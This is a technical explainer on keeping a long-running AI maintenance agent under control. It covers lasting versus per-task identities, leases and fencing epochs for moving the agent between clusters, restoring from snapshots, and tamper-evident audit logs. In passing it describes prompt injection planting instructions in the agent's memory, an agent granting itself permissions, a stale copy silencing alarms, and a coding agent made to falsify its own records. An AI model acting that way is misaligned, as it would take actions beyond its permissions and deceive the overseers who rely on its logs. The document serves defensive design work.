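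A lasting identity is useful when the agent's work has lasting effects. If the example agent changes a setting on day 8 and the change causes a failure on day 71, an investigator can search for one name. Services can also keep one entry for the agent on an access list instead of thousands. Carleton's draft, written for agents that may persist for months, forbids giving an old identifier to a new agent, even after a change of display name. It also notes that agents can come to own documents and other records, which someone must inherit when the agent is retired.

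The case for short-lived identities is based on how agents use permissions. Artis, writing for the Cloud Security Alliance, argues that agents are unpredictable and often temporary, and that designers should set their access at run time instead of fitting them into an identity model built for other software. A lasting identity tends to collect permissions. After 60 days, the example agent might still have access that it needed only for a repair on day 9, and an attacker could use all of its access through a single prompt injection. If the agent gets a new identity for each task, the access for the repair ends with the repair. Giving each running copy its own identity, instead of a shared name, also lets an auditor tell which of three copies deleted a file.

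But an agent's memory can carry over from one task to the next even when its name changes. If a hostile web page plants a false instruction in the example agent's memory during one task, the instruction may still be there in the next, when the agent has a different name. An investigator would then have to discover that both names belonged to the same agent. An identity per task works best for agents that, unlike the example agent, also start each task with an empty memory.

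Much of the disagreement goes away if the lasting name and the permission are kept apart. An operator could combine them like this:

1. The registry keeps one permanent record for the agent, with an upper limit on what it may ever do.
2. For each task, the harness proves the agent's lasting identity and asks for the permissions it needs.
3. The issuer checks the request against the upper limit and signs a credential that lasts, say, 15 minutes.
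4. The credential names the agent, the running copy, the task and any user involved.
5. The services record all four, and the credential expires.

If the example agent did 40 tasks a day, it would use 3,600 task credentials in 90 days, all linked to one name. Someone who stole one would get access for a single task, for at most 15 minutes. A task that ran longer would need a renewal. Existing standards cover most of this. OAuth already has fields for the agent and the user, and NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension for describing permissions in more detail. The IETF draft doesn't require separate fields for the task and the running copy, so different companies may record them differently.

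The second step is the hardest because somebody has to work out which permissions "fix the backup system" requires. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues does not cover this translation. The language model will probably do much of it, so a planted instruction could also make the agent request more permissions than it needs. The fixed upper limit in the first step is therefore essential, and the model must not be able to change it.

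### What the proposals leave open about moving

None of these proposals gives a procedure for moving a running agent. Kasselman and colleagues mention where a program runs only as one kind of evidence an issuer might check. An operator planning the example agent's move on day 40 would have to settle several matters without guidance from the proposals.

The draft requires an agent's identifier to stay stable for the lifetime of the identity, but doesn't define when that lifetime ends. It also permits the issuer's checks to influence which identifier an agent receives. Two operators could therefore both follow the draft, with one treating the agent on cluster B as the same agent and the other registering it as a new one.

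A change of name can also cancel the user's permission. If cluster B has its own trust domain, the authorization server should refuse the agent's new name, because it issued Dana's refresh token to the old one. Dana is on leave until day 51 and can't approve the agent again before then. The standards for access across organisations carry a user's permission from one authorization server to another, but they don't establish that two names belong to the same agent. If the name stays the same, the refresh token will probably work from cluster B, even if Dana would not have agreed to the move. An operator could include the agent's location in the token and require fresh consent when it changes, but the draft does not require this.

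Carleton's design would hide an agent's move between clusters on the same platform, because services receive only the platform's signed statement. If the agent moved to a different platform, services would treat it as a new agent, because they record the issuer and the identifier together.

The old copy's access must also end. Under Carleton's proposal, a platform retires an agent by ceasing to sign statements for it. In the draft's example, a statement lasts five minutes. If a service exchanged one for a one-hour access token just before it expired, the old copy could keep its access for up to 65 minutes after the platform stops signing. Carleton acknowledges that no signal yet exists for telling an authorization server that an identifier has been permanently retired. Such a signal would not work for a move, because the identifier has to remain valid on cluster B while services refuse the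 copy on cluster A.

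## How can an agent move itself without leaving two copies in charge?

Suppose that on day 40, before the planned move, a network link fails at 09:00 and cluster A stops answering. The example agent is still running there, but the operator assumes the cluster has lost power and at 09:10 starts the agent on cluster B from last night's backup. When the link recovers at 09:30, two agents have the same name, nearly the same memories and valid credentials. If the first was halfway through replacing a database, it carries on, and the second may start the job again.

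Kubernetes can produce this failure within a single cluster. For programs that need a fixed identity, it normally runs at most one copy under each name. If a node stops responding, Kubernetes waits before starting a replacement, unless someone removes the node's record or forces the deletion of the old copy. Kubernetes' *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods* warns that a forced deletion frees the name immediately, without confirming that the old copy has stopped. An operator who forces the deletion is asserting that the old copy will never make contact again, which nobody can know when the machine isn't responding. A maintenance agent with permission to run that command could create a second running copy of itself.

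### Leases

A lease gives its holder control of something for a limited time. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed them for keeping copies of files consistent, with terms of about 10 seconds. The holder has to keep renewing the lease. If it becomes unreachable, the server waits for the lease to run out and doesn't need to find out whether the holder is still running.

The two sides must not disagree about when the lease ends, so the holder counts a shorter term than the server:

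holder's term = server's term − delivery and processing time − allowance for clock error

If the server grants 10 seconds, the message takes 0.1 seconds to arrive and be processed, and the clocks may differ by 0.5 seconds, the holder must stop after 9.4 seconds.

An operator could require the agent to hold a lease before it acts. Cluster A's copy would lose its lease soon after the link failed, and cluster B's copy could then take over. Kubernetes includes software for this. By default, the copy in charge gives up after failing to renew its lease for 10 seconds, and the others wait 15 seconds before taking over, so this tolerates one clock running up to about 1.5 times as fast as another. But Kubernetes' *package leaderelection* states that the software does not guarantee that only one copy acts as leader.

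Kleppmann (2016) explains why a lease alone can't guarantee that only one copy is in charge. A program may confirm that its lease is valid and then freeze for a minute because the computer is busy. When it resumes, it sends its request even though the lease has expired. Such pauses have lasted several minutes, and in one incident at GitHub the network delayed messages by about 90 seconds. A second check just before sending doesn't solve the problem, because the pause can come after that check too. Agents widen the gap between check and request, since a harness might check the lease and then wait two minutes for the language model to compose a command.

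### Fencing and epochs

Kleppmann solves this by numbering the leases. Suppose one program gets lease 33 and freezes, and a second gets lease 34 and writes to a file store. When the first program resumes and sends a write numbered 33, the store rejects it because it has already accepted one numbered 34. This technique is called fencing, and the number is a fencing token. For an agent, the epoch serves as this number and rises each time a different copy takes charge.

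The service that receives the request has to check the number. The etcd database, which clusters often use to keep such records, includes two small programs that reproduce the expired-lease failure and then prevent it by having the storage program check each number.

If each service stores only the highest epoch number it has seen, a database that hasn't yet received a request from cluster B will still accept epoch 7 from cluster A. The new copy can prevent most of these cases by contacting every service before it starts work. Chubby, Google's lock service, offers a stricter method. According to a summary by mwhittaker, the holder of a lock can pass a server a string containing the lock's generation number, and the server can check with Chubby that the string is still valid. For servers that can't check, Chubby can delay any takeover of a lock for a set time, which makes an overlap less likely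 but doesn't rule it out.

The epoch number must also come from a reliable source. A counter on one machine is lost if that machine fails, and separate counters on several machines can fall out of sync, so Kleppmann expects the machines to need a consensus protocol, a procedure for agreeing on a single answer. Kleppmann assumes that programs may be slow but report their epochs correctly. An agent that could write its own epoch into a request could choose a higher one, so the issuer should put the epoch inside the signed credential.

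### The six phases of a planned move

Zhao and Zhao apply these ideas to a whole agent. Their procedure for runtime-independent persistent agents (RIPA) has six phases:

| Phase | What happens to the example agent |
|---|---|
| Quiesce and fence | The agent on cluster A takes no new work and finishes or cancels its current work. The harness raises the epoch. |
| Checkpoint | The harness saves the agent's memory, unfinished tasks and place in each message queue, along with the versions of its identity and code. |
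| Validate | Cluster B checks the hashes, formats and ancestry, and confirms that it can do what the tasks require, before changing anything. |
| Bind | The harness on cluster B connects to that cluster's own tools, model and credentials. |
| Rehydrate | The harness loads the saved state and opens new model sessions, but still admits no work. |
| Verify and resume | The harness runs health checks, acquires the new epoch, finds out whether any uncertain action took effect, and continues the same tasks. |

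If the move fails before the last phase, the operator can return to cluster A only after confirming that no copy is active on cluster B. Once cluster B is active, cluster A must stay fenced even if it reconnects.

The agent can do much of this work, including the checkpoint, the validation and the health checks. People decide whether to activate the new copy and release secrets to it, unless they deliberately delegate those decisions. This division makes sense for an agent that reads untrusted text, because if a planted error message led the example agent to try to move, the agent could prepare the move but couldn't put the new copy in charge.

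The saved bundle is safer if it refers to secrets instead of containing them. Copies of the bundle may remain on cluster A, in transit and in backups, and any copy that contained secrets would include a working key. A private key copied to cluster B would also remain on cluster A, so both clusters could sign as the agent and no service could tell them apart by the key. If each cluster has its own key, the operator can revoke cluster A's without interrupting cluster B.

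The first phase needs cluster A's cooperation, which the operator in the opening example didn't have. In Zhao and Zhao's software, exporting the agent fences the old host, and the two hosts share no lock. They acknowledge that keeping only one copy active therefore depends on the people in charge following the procedure.

### How far the tests go

In their first test, Zhao and Zhao moved an established agent between computers, harnesses and chat services. Its epoch rose from 8 to 14 over these changes and the restarts they involved. The receiving computer verified 76 files on the outward trip and 77 on the return, and the old host remained fenced after each handover. That agent had no unfinished work, so a second study tested moving one that did.

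In the second study, an agent on a laptop put four records into a standard form, saved the result and paused. A desktop imported nine files, checked the saved result against its hash, resumed the same task and added up the totals correctly. The laptop blocked the agent from restarting. When Zhao and Zhao repeated the process with a missing or damaged result file, the software rejected the attempt.

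In the largest study, agents moved from Codex to Muse, another AI system, and back. Each agent received three whole numbers and a multiplier. Codex computed a subtotal and paused, Muse multiplied it on a second host, and Codex then had to recall the answer and one memory from each host. After a qualifying run, all five round trips succeeded on the first attempt. Five control runs, in which an agent did the same calculation on one host with a pause but no move, also succeeded on the first attempt.

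Five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%. A person also passed messages to and from Muse and coordinated the runs, and Zhao and Zhao excluded an earlier pilot that had needed manual recovery. The fencing results are more useful here. Seven agents moved, counting the qualifying run and a planned interruption, and all 14 copies they left behind refused to run.

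For the planned interruption, Zhao and Zhao killed the Muse process after it had received a request and before it replied. The software paused the task with its saved state intact, and a new process completed the task once. Zhao and Zhao then submitted a reply under the old request number, and the software rejected it.

None of these calculations used tools or outside services, so the studies provide no evidence about a crash during a payment or server deletion, or about a copy that ignores the fence. The software can leave an import half finished if the operating system kills it at the wrong moment. It won't activate such an import through the normal route, but Zhao and Zhao haven't shown that it can always recover automatically.

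### Judging each change under the old rules

*Beyond Memory* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a small control program, the Continuity Kernel, that sits between an agent and its stored state. The kernel may store many versions of that state, but only one, called the head, is in force. Models, tools and people can propose a new version, and each proposal names the head it would replace. If two copies of an agent propose changes to the same head, at most one succeeds. Once one does, the other proposal is out of date and the kernel rejects it.

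The kernel checks each proposal as a whole against the existing authority, which He and Yu call Γ. It works out the authority after the change, Γ′, only if that check succeeds, so a proposal can't supply its own permission. Suppose the example agent submits a proposal that gives it permission to edit access lists and also edits one. A system that installed the new permission first would allow the edit, but the kernel rejects the proposal because Γ doesn't include that permission.

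An agent could still gain power in two steps if the existing rules, Γ, let it grant itself new permissions. The kernel would install the grant, and the agent's next proposal could use it. Whoever writes the policy has to prevent such grants.

A handover changes the record of which copy may write. If the example agent starts at epoch 7, the planned move looks like this:

| Step | Epoch | Who may change the agent's state |
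|---|---|---|
| Prepare: name cluster B as the target | 7 | Cluster A |
| Fence cluster A | 8 | Nobody |
| Activate cluster B | 8 | Cluster B |

He and Yu deliberately include the gap with no authorised writer. If cluster B crashes before it is activated, the agent is unavailable, but the crash can't leave two copies in charge. The operator can try cluster B again or choose a third cluster. Choosing a third cluster raises the epoch to 9, so cluster B can't take over if it recovers later. Because the record doesn't have to be on the old host, this kind of fencing should also work when cluster A isn't responding.

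The kernel treats restoring a backup as a new change. The operator chooses which parts of the state to restore, but can't restore permissions, revocations or the epoch. If the operator restores the agent's day-60 memory on day 70, a credential cancelled on day 65 stays cancelled. The restored version follows the day-70 version in the agent's history, so the ten days in between remain on record. *Always-On Agents* criticises other research for adding rollback without requiring that it never expand an agent's authority. The kernel has that rule, but it can't make an outside company refuse an old key.

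### What the model check covers

He and Yu checked the rules with a Python program that tries every sequence of up to seven steps in a simplified kernel. The model has one agent history, one original writer, two possible successors, 13 proposal numbers and four numbers for outside effects. It includes stale proposals, missing evidence, competing writers and an attacker who tries to authorise their own changes. The program found 2,808,230 reachable states and 5,526,474 transitions that changed the state. None violated the rules He and Yu had written into the program. The kernel rejected all 395,905 attempts that lacked authority.

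No sequence in the check contained more than two complete handovers, because each takes at least three steps. The check would have missed a fault that takes eight steps to appear, and the example agent's kernel might process thousands of changes in 90 days. The model also treats installing a new version as a single step. A real database can crash partway through, and the check doesn't test whether a particular database handles that correctly.

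The safety claims also assume that nobody has a credential or other route that bypasses the kernel, which is a hard condition to meet when the agent has administrator rights. The check is good evidence that the rules are consistent with each other, but weak evidence that any real installation is safe.

### When cluster A comes back at epoch 7

Now return to the network failure. At 09:05 the operator fences cluster A, which raises the epoch to 8, and deletes the agent's registration entry there. At 09:10 cluster B takes over. When the link recovers at 09:30, the old copy still believes it is in charge at epoch 7:

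| What the old copy tries | What the receiver checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Save a new memory | The kernel checks the writer, epoch and head | Refused |
| Restart a server through the operator's deployment service | The epoch in the signed credential | Refused once the service knows about epoch 8 |
| Delete an old backup | The certificate only | Works until the certificate expires, at 10:00 at the latest |
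| Silence an alarm at the monitoring company | The API key only | Works until someone cancels the key |

The last row is the most troublesome because the monitoring company doesn't check epochs and can't tell the two copies apart if they use the same API key. The old copy could silence an alarm about a server that the new copy is trying to repair. The operator should therefore give cluster B a new key and revoke the one on cluster A.

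Neither RIPA nor He and Yu's Continuity Kernel can restrain a detached copy with usable credentials unless outside services refuse it. Zhao and Zhao acknowledge this and list three remedies: services that check the epoch, cancellation of the credentials, or an external authority that decides which copy may act. The Continuity Kernel governs only the state behind it, so a copy that has stopped using the kernel can still call any service that accepts its keys. A thief who copies the agent's disk creates the same situation as cluster A's return, except that the thief's copy won't stop when the operator asks it to.

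The operator could put a gateway in front of the monitoring company. The gateway would hold the API key, check the epoch of each request and forward only those from the current copy. This works only if the key has never been on cluster A and the agent doesn't have administrator access to the gateway.

For services that check only certificates, the operator can treat the certificate as a lease. After deleting the registration entry, they would wait until 10:05, five minutes after the certificate expires, to allow for clock error, and close any open sessions before starting cluster B. That leaves the system without its maintenance agent for about an hour. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on whether the lock prevents damage or only duplicated work, a distinction Kleppmann draws. Running two copies wastes a little money if both only check disk space, but could destroy a database if both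 replace it. During the wait, cluster B could therefore be allowed to read but not to change anything.

### Restoring from a saved state

An agent restored after a crash may have no rival copy, but it still has to deal with whatever it did after the save. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, ran 347 test tasks on each of five agent frameworks. They restored each of the 1,735 runs from a randomly chosen saved state and looked for five kinds of failure:

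| Failure | Example for a maintenance agent | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The saved state leaves out something the agent needs | The agent remembers that a settings file passed its checks, but the file has reverted to an unchecked version | 67.2% |
| Parts of the saved state come from different moments | The files date from before a repair and the conversation from after it | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | A person on the saved contact list has left the company | 11.4% |
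| The agent chooses differently the second time | The agent applies an approval for one plan to another | 67.7% |
| The agent has no record of something it did outside | A new credential remains active and nobody is tracking it | 2.3% |

The last figure is low mainly because few of the test tasks changed anything in an outside service, whereas a maintenance agent makes such changes all day. Wu and colleagues used a broad definition of security relevance, counting any difference that could make the task fail or change its outcome. But they also built attacks on 30 of the failures, using malicious instructions that the agent loaded as part of its task, and all 30 worked.

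Their example of the last failure involves key replacement. An agent requests a new credential from a cloud service, which creates one, but the agent crashes before recording it. The restored agent requests another, which it uses and later replaces, while the first stays active with no one responsible for it. A one-hour certificate would soon expire, but a permanent API key could remain usable for years. After every restore, the harness should get a list of the agent's active credentials from each issuer and cancel any that don't match its own records.

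Changing the order of the steps doesn't fix this. Wu and colleagues built 96 small workflows, each with a lasting outside effect such as a payment, and forced a failure between the action and the record of its completion. When the agent acted first and recorded afterwards, 90 of the 96 went wrong, typically by repeating the action. When it recorded first, 93 went wrong, because the restored agent skipped an action that had never happened. Because every run was made to fail between the two steps, the results don't measure how often the problem occurs in practice.

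Zhao and Zhao's design avoids both errors when the outside service can report a request's status or recognise duplicates. The harness first records the intended action with a fixed request number, and records the result separately. After a crash, it checks with the service whether the request took effect, or resends it under the same number if the service recognises duplicates. The harness should resend the saved request rather than have the language model rewrite it. If the service offers neither option, the harness must stop rather than resend the request or assume it succeeded.

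Restoring the issuer can also bring back old credentials. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report about HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores secrets and issues tokens. Someone used a single-use token to make a snapshot of Vault's database. When they restored the snapshot, the used token reappeared, and they couldn't revoke it. An operator who restores an issuer should therefore check its credentials against a list of cancellations stored elsewhere before letting it answer requests.

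### Snapshots that copy the keys

Of the five frameworks that Wu and colleagues tested, only E2B showed neither of the first two failures. It saves a snapshot of a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer), including its memory, so the files and running programs all come from the same moment. But the memory may also contain the harness's private key, and E2B can start several machines from one snapshot, each of which would then begin with the same key.

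Cloud companies can start programs faster by cloning a prepared machine. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) explains that loading and preparing code takes up most of the start-up time in services such as AWS Lambda, and that cloning avoids this. The operator then has to protect the secrets in the saved memory and make each clone unique again.

Rotation may not give the clones different keys. Programs generate keys from random numbers, and a snapshot can include the random number generator's internal state, so two clones that each create a new key might create the same one. Some signature methods, including common forms of ECDSA, also reveal the private key if a program signs two different messages with the same random value. The FOSDEM talk *#snapsafety* explains that Linux can now refresh its own generator after cloning, but that generators inside individual programs may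 still produce identical output.

A virtual machine can detect that it is a copy. UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* specifies a random 128-bit number that the host supplies to each machine. The number changes when someone clones the machine, restores it from a snapshot or backup, or starts it elsewhere after a disaster. It stays the same through an ordinary restart or a live migration, in which a running machine moves between hosts without reverting to an earlier state.

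The example agent's harness could check this number before each action. If the number had changed, the harness would discard its keys, refresh its random number generator and ask the issuer for new credentials. The number can't show which copy should be in charge, so the issuer would still have to check the epoch record. It also doesn't protect against someone who has copied the machine on purpose and removed the check.

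Duplicate keys can also come from a template. An article on Habr describes 100 virtual machines cloned from one that had already run. The network treated them as separate machines, but each had the template's machine ID, the keys that identify a server to remote users, and a VPN private key. An operator who starts agents from a template should create the template before the harness first contacts an issuer, and search it for keys before using it.

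## How can the record of its actions survive key changes and moves?

In June, a customer notices that a week of orders is missing. They were lost in February, at 02:14 on day 41, when a program overwrote the `orders` table with an old backup. The example agent had moved to cluster B the day before. The certificate it used that night expired within the hour, the agent retired at the end of March, and the operator has since wiped cluster A.

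An investigator has to establish which agent sent a request and from which cluster, whose permission and which key it used, and whether anything is missing from the log. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

### The minimum record

Kasselman and colleagues require durable logs in which an auditor can detect tampering, and list seven things to record:

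| Required field | Value for the restore |
|---|---|
| Authenticated agent identifier | `spiffe://acme-ops/agents/maintenance` |
| User or system it acted for, if any | `dana@acme.example` |
| Resource or tool | `https://db.acme.example` |
| Action requested, and the decision | `backup.restore`, allowed |
| Time, and a number that links related records | Day 41 at 02:14:09, request 8841 |
| Evidence about the agent's condition or risk that influenced the decision | Cluster B passed its checks |
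| Later withdrawal or reduction of access, and its cause | None |

The investigator couldn't tell from these fields which table the agent restored or which backup it used. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that the list includes the action but not its arguments. The list also omits the key and the epoch. An agent that uses 48 keys a day should add both, so the investigator can tell which copy was acting.

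*Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a signed record that covers the exact bytes of the approved request. A second record covers a hash of the request that the harness sent. If the two don't match, the request changed after approval. Neither the agent nor the services should log whole tokens, because anyone who read the log could use them. A token's number or hash is enough to identify it.

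### Chaining the entries

A log can make later edits detectable if each entry comes with a hash that depends on everything before it. If e_i is entry number i, H is a hash function, and || means joining two pieces of data end to end, then

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || e_i)

*Mandato* (2026), a system that checks agents' actions against signed permissions, chains its records of decisions this way. Here is a short chain, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

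| i | Entry | Hash of | h_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restart server 12 | `0000` and entry 1 | `a3f1` |
| 2 | Delete the backup from day 3 | `a3f1` and entry 2 | `7b20` |
| 3 | Replace the agent's key | `7b20` and entry 3 | `e95c` |
| 4 | Restore the `orders` table | `e95c` and entry 4 | `41d8` |

If someone changes "day 3" to "day 30" in entry 2, its hash is no longer `7b20`, and an auditor who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch. But if someone deletes entry 4, the remaining three entries still form a valid chain. Someone who can write to the whole log can also change entry 2 and recalculate the hashes from there on. The new chain is also valid, so only someone who knows that the old one ended in `41d8` can tell that it has changed.

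*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested this on artificial logs of 10,000 events. A chain alone caught edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions tested, missing only those at the last entry. It caught none of the forks, in which a second recorder produced a different but internally consistent history.

Digital signatures prevent forgery by anyone without the signing key, but an attacker who controls the harness has the current key. The operator therefore needs to give the latest hash, called a checkpoint, to an outside party at regular intervals. If that party received `41d8` at noon, any later log in which entry 4 is changed or missing won't match that hash. An attacker could still rewrite entries made since the last checkpoint, which is up to an hour of history if checkpoints are hourly.

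Bindschaedler and colleagues published their checkpoints on a public blockchain, and this exposed every fork. They estimate that a checkpoint every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a secondary network, or $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. They think a blockchain is worthwhile mainly when organisations in a dispute haven't agreed beforehand on whom to trust. The example agent's operator can probably use an ordinary timestamping service instead.

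### Checking one entry among a million

An auditor may need thousands of other entries to check one entry against a checkpoint in a plain chain. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing those hashes in pairs, and so on until a single hash, the root, covers the whole log.

In a log of eight entries, an auditor can check entry 3 with three other hashes:

1. Combine the hash of entry 3 with the hash of entry 4.
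2. Combine the result with the hash that covers entries 1 and 2.
3. Combine that with the hash that covers entries 5 to 8, and compare the result with the root.

These three hashes are an inclusion proof. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The auditor doesn't have to see the other entries, which may concern other customers.

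The best-known logs of this kind belong to Certificate Transparency, a system that records website certificates publicly so that a site's owner can notice one they never requested. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) also defines a consistency proof, which shows that a later version of the log contains the earlier one unchanged. If an auditor saved the root when the log had four entries and it now has eight, the proof is the single hash covering entries 5 to 8, and combining that hash with the old root must give the new root. For a log of a million entries, a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes.

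Whoever runs the log could still keep two histories, each with valid proofs, and show one to the operator and the other to the investigator. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that readers must treat each log as a trusted third party. Independent witnesses can reduce the trust required. Each signs a new root only after checking that it is consistent with the last root it signed. If a reader requires signatures from three of five witnesses, two conflicting histories need six signatures, so at least one witness must have signed both.

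### Checking a signature after the key has expired

An old signature can still be verified mathematically after its certificate expires. The investigator can check it in June with the agent's certificate from that night, the issuer's certificates above it, and the root key that was in use then. The operator has to keep all of these, along with the times of any revocations. The run's 4,320 agent certificates take up only a few megabytes.

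However, the signature doesn't prove when the agent signed the entry. Someone who had copied the key from day 41 could sign a false entry in June and date it February. A trusted timestamp prevents this. The log service sends a hash of the signed entry to a timestamping authority, which adds the time and signs both. If the certificate was valid from 02:00 to 03:00 and the timestamp is from 02:20, the signature existed while the key was in normal use. One timestamp on a Merkle root covers every entry under it. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for sealing records of agent runs, combines timestamps and a Merkle log with a signing identity similar to a SPIFFE ID.

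The timestamp authority's signature algorithm can also become unsafe. Before it does, the operator should get a new timestamp that covers the old records and their old timestamps. Once attackers can forge the older signatures, a new timestamp can't show which records were genuine. An operator who moves to post-quantum algorithms should therefore re-stamp existing logs.

### Limiting what a stolen key can forge

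If an agent signs its record with one long-lived key, a thief who steals the key on day 60 could forge entries for day 41. A forward-secure signature scheme prevents this by replacing the private key at the end of each period using a one-way function, s_(t+1) = f(s_t), and erasing the old one. The public key stays the same, and each signature includes its period number. The thief can calculate the keys for day 61 onwards from the day-60 key, but can't recover the key for day 41. *NovaFabric* describes an earlier design by Schneier and Kelsey that uses hashes in a similar way to protect entries written before an attacker takes over the machine.

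The example agent already gets much of this protection because SPIRE gives it a new, unrelated key every 30 minutes. But the harness must erase each old key, and a snapshot of the machine's memory taken on the night of day 41 would preserve the key in use at the time. Auditors must also reject any entry whose timestamp falls outside its certificate's validity period.

Neither method stops the thief from deleting old entries, so the operator still needs outside checkpoints. The methods also can't protect new entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that nobody can trust what a host records after an attacker has full control of it.

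### The rotation entry

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose four types of audit record, for conversations with users, actions, delegations and changes in permission. They don't define one specifically for a new key or a new host. Their record of a permission change is a good model, though, because it contains the previous state, the new state, the trigger and whoever was responsible. A rotation entry for the example agent could look like this:

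| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Entry number and previous hash | 448,310; `b7e2…` |
| Event and time | Key rotation, day 41 at 02:00:03 |
| Agent and epoch | `spiffe://acme-ops/agents/maintenance`, epoch 8 |
| Old key | Hash `51c9…` |
| New key | Hash `e08a…`, certificate valid from 02:00 to 03:00 |
| Reason | Scheduled renewal |
| Signatures | Old key, new key, issuer |

If the record of the 02:14 restore contains the key hash `e08a…`, the investigator can trace the hash to this entry and then to cluster B's copy of the agent.

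The old key's signature links the new key to the old one, and the new key's signature shows that the harness holds the new key. A thief with the old key could produce both signatures for a key of their own, so the issuer must countersign after checking the agent. The certificate alone isn't enough, because it identifies the new key but not the one it replaced. SPIRE signs certificates but not log entries, so the operator would have to add a small service beside the issuer to countersign the entries.

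Some rotations won't have all three signatures. After the power cut on day 12, the old key might be gone, so only the new key and the issuer could sign the entry. If the operator replaces a key because of a suspected theft, the old key's signature can't be trusted. That entry should include the earliest time the thief could have had the key, so that investigators know which entries to doubt.

### The migration entry

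The entry for the move on day 40 has to connect two hosts as well as two keys:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Event, time and reason | Migration, day 40 at 14:20, planned move |
| Name before and after | `spiffe://acme-ops/agents/maintenance`, unchanged |
| From | Cluster A, epoch 7, key `2f66…` |
| To | Cluster B, epoch 8, key `83ad…` |
| Last entry from cluster A | Number 441,203, hash `c91b…` |
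| Saved state | Hash `6d04…` |
| Unfinished actions | Request 8790, result unknown |
| Approved by | The operator on duty |
| Signatures | Cluster A's key, cluster B's key, issuer |

The log service calculates this entry's hash from `c91b…`, so a single chain continues across the move. The entry is signed with cluster A's key before the operator revokes that key. If cluster B were in a different trust domain, the entry would contain both names, providing a link between them that would otherwise be missing.

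When cluster A is unreachable, it can't sign the entry or report its last hash. The log service can use the last hash it received and mark the entry as provisional. If cluster A later reconnects with 20 minutes of entries, the service should store them as a separate branch under epoch 7 rather than discard them or insert them before the migration, because they may be the best evidence of what the old copy did after the operator replaced it.

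### Where the log must live

Only the harness can write to the log in L3M, the Amazon runtime described earlier. This keeps the model from altering its own history, but the log's integrity then depends on the harness. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none whose records an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote them.

They also gave aider, a coding agent, a hash chain and made it falsify its own record in 28 runs. It left out a reply from the model in half the runs and invented a sentence in the other half. The chain verified every time because nobody had changed the entries after aider wrote them. A ledger outside the harness exposed the falsification in all 28 runs.

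Harnesses also omit information from records without any attacker. SWE-agent, another coding agent, left some of the model's tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 unmodified runs. It rejects certain replies, such as those with several tool calls, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Human readers don't reliably notice changes to records. When Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each, panels of three human readers flagged 37% of them, along with 10% of the originals.

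The outside ledger recorded every message between the harness and the model, along with the processes started and files changed on the machine. The harness couldn't write to the ledger and could reach the network only through the program that logged its messages. In a test with the comparison rules fixed in advance, the ledger exposed 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 unaltered records. Each run was a coding task of at most seven minutes, so the results support keeping a second record but are weaker evidence of how well one would work over 90 days.

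The example agent's administrator rights break one of the experiment's assumptions, because on its own cluster the agent could stop the program that logs processes or edit the files that program writes. The log therefore has to be on machines the agent can't administer, and the agent's messages to the model should pass through a logging program on those machines too. The database, the deployment service and the issuer should send their own records straight to the log service. Kühlewind and Birkholz want such records to describe the request as the service received it, not as the agent reported it.

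The operator could divide access like this:

| Who | May add | May delete |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's harness | Its own entries | Nothing |
| Issuer and other services | Their own entries | Nothing |
| Log service | Entry numbers, times, signatures and checkpoints | Nothing |
| Two log administrators acting together | A record of each deletion | Contents past their retention date |
| Outside witness | Its signature on a root | Nothing |

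The log administrators shouldn't be the people who run the agent, and they shouldn't log in with certificates from the agent's issuer. Otherwise, an agent that can create registration entries for itself could obtain a certificate in an administrator's name and delete its own history.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders must still trust the operator if the log is entirely under the operator's control. An investigator could detect a rewritten ledger by comparing it with the model provider's copies of the calls, if the provider still has them four months later. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched their ledger exactly.

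Ninety days of entries may also contain a lot of personal data. Bindschaedler and colleagues keep only hashes and basic details in the chain, and store the full contents separately in encrypted form. The operator can give an auditor the keys to three events without revealing the others. To erase an event permanently, the operator must destroy the key from which the event's key was derived, because otherwise someone could derive the event's key again. The chain can still be checked after the erasure.

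### Standards for transparency logs

The IETF's SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) group is standardising logs of this kind, originally for tracing products and software. Its architecture document, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), became a proposed standard in June. The matching programming interface was in final editing, according to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page.

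Under SCITT, the issuer of a statement signs it and sends it to a transparency service, which adds it to an append-only log and returns a signed receipt. Anyone with the statement and the receipt can later show that the statement was in the log. The example agent's operator could register the migration entry and periodic Merkle roots of the action record instead of registering every action.

Several papers adapt SCITT to agents. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) proposes registering each action's receipt to protect against deletion of the latest records or creation of a second history. A chain signed only by the agent can't protect against either. In *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), the operator issues the records but an independent custodian runs the log. This separation is the more important feature for an agent that administers its own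 host.

None of these agent formats is a standard yet. *Agent Action Receipts* (Sahu, 2026) lists seven other drafts on signed or chained records, so an operator who picks a format now may have to convert the log later.

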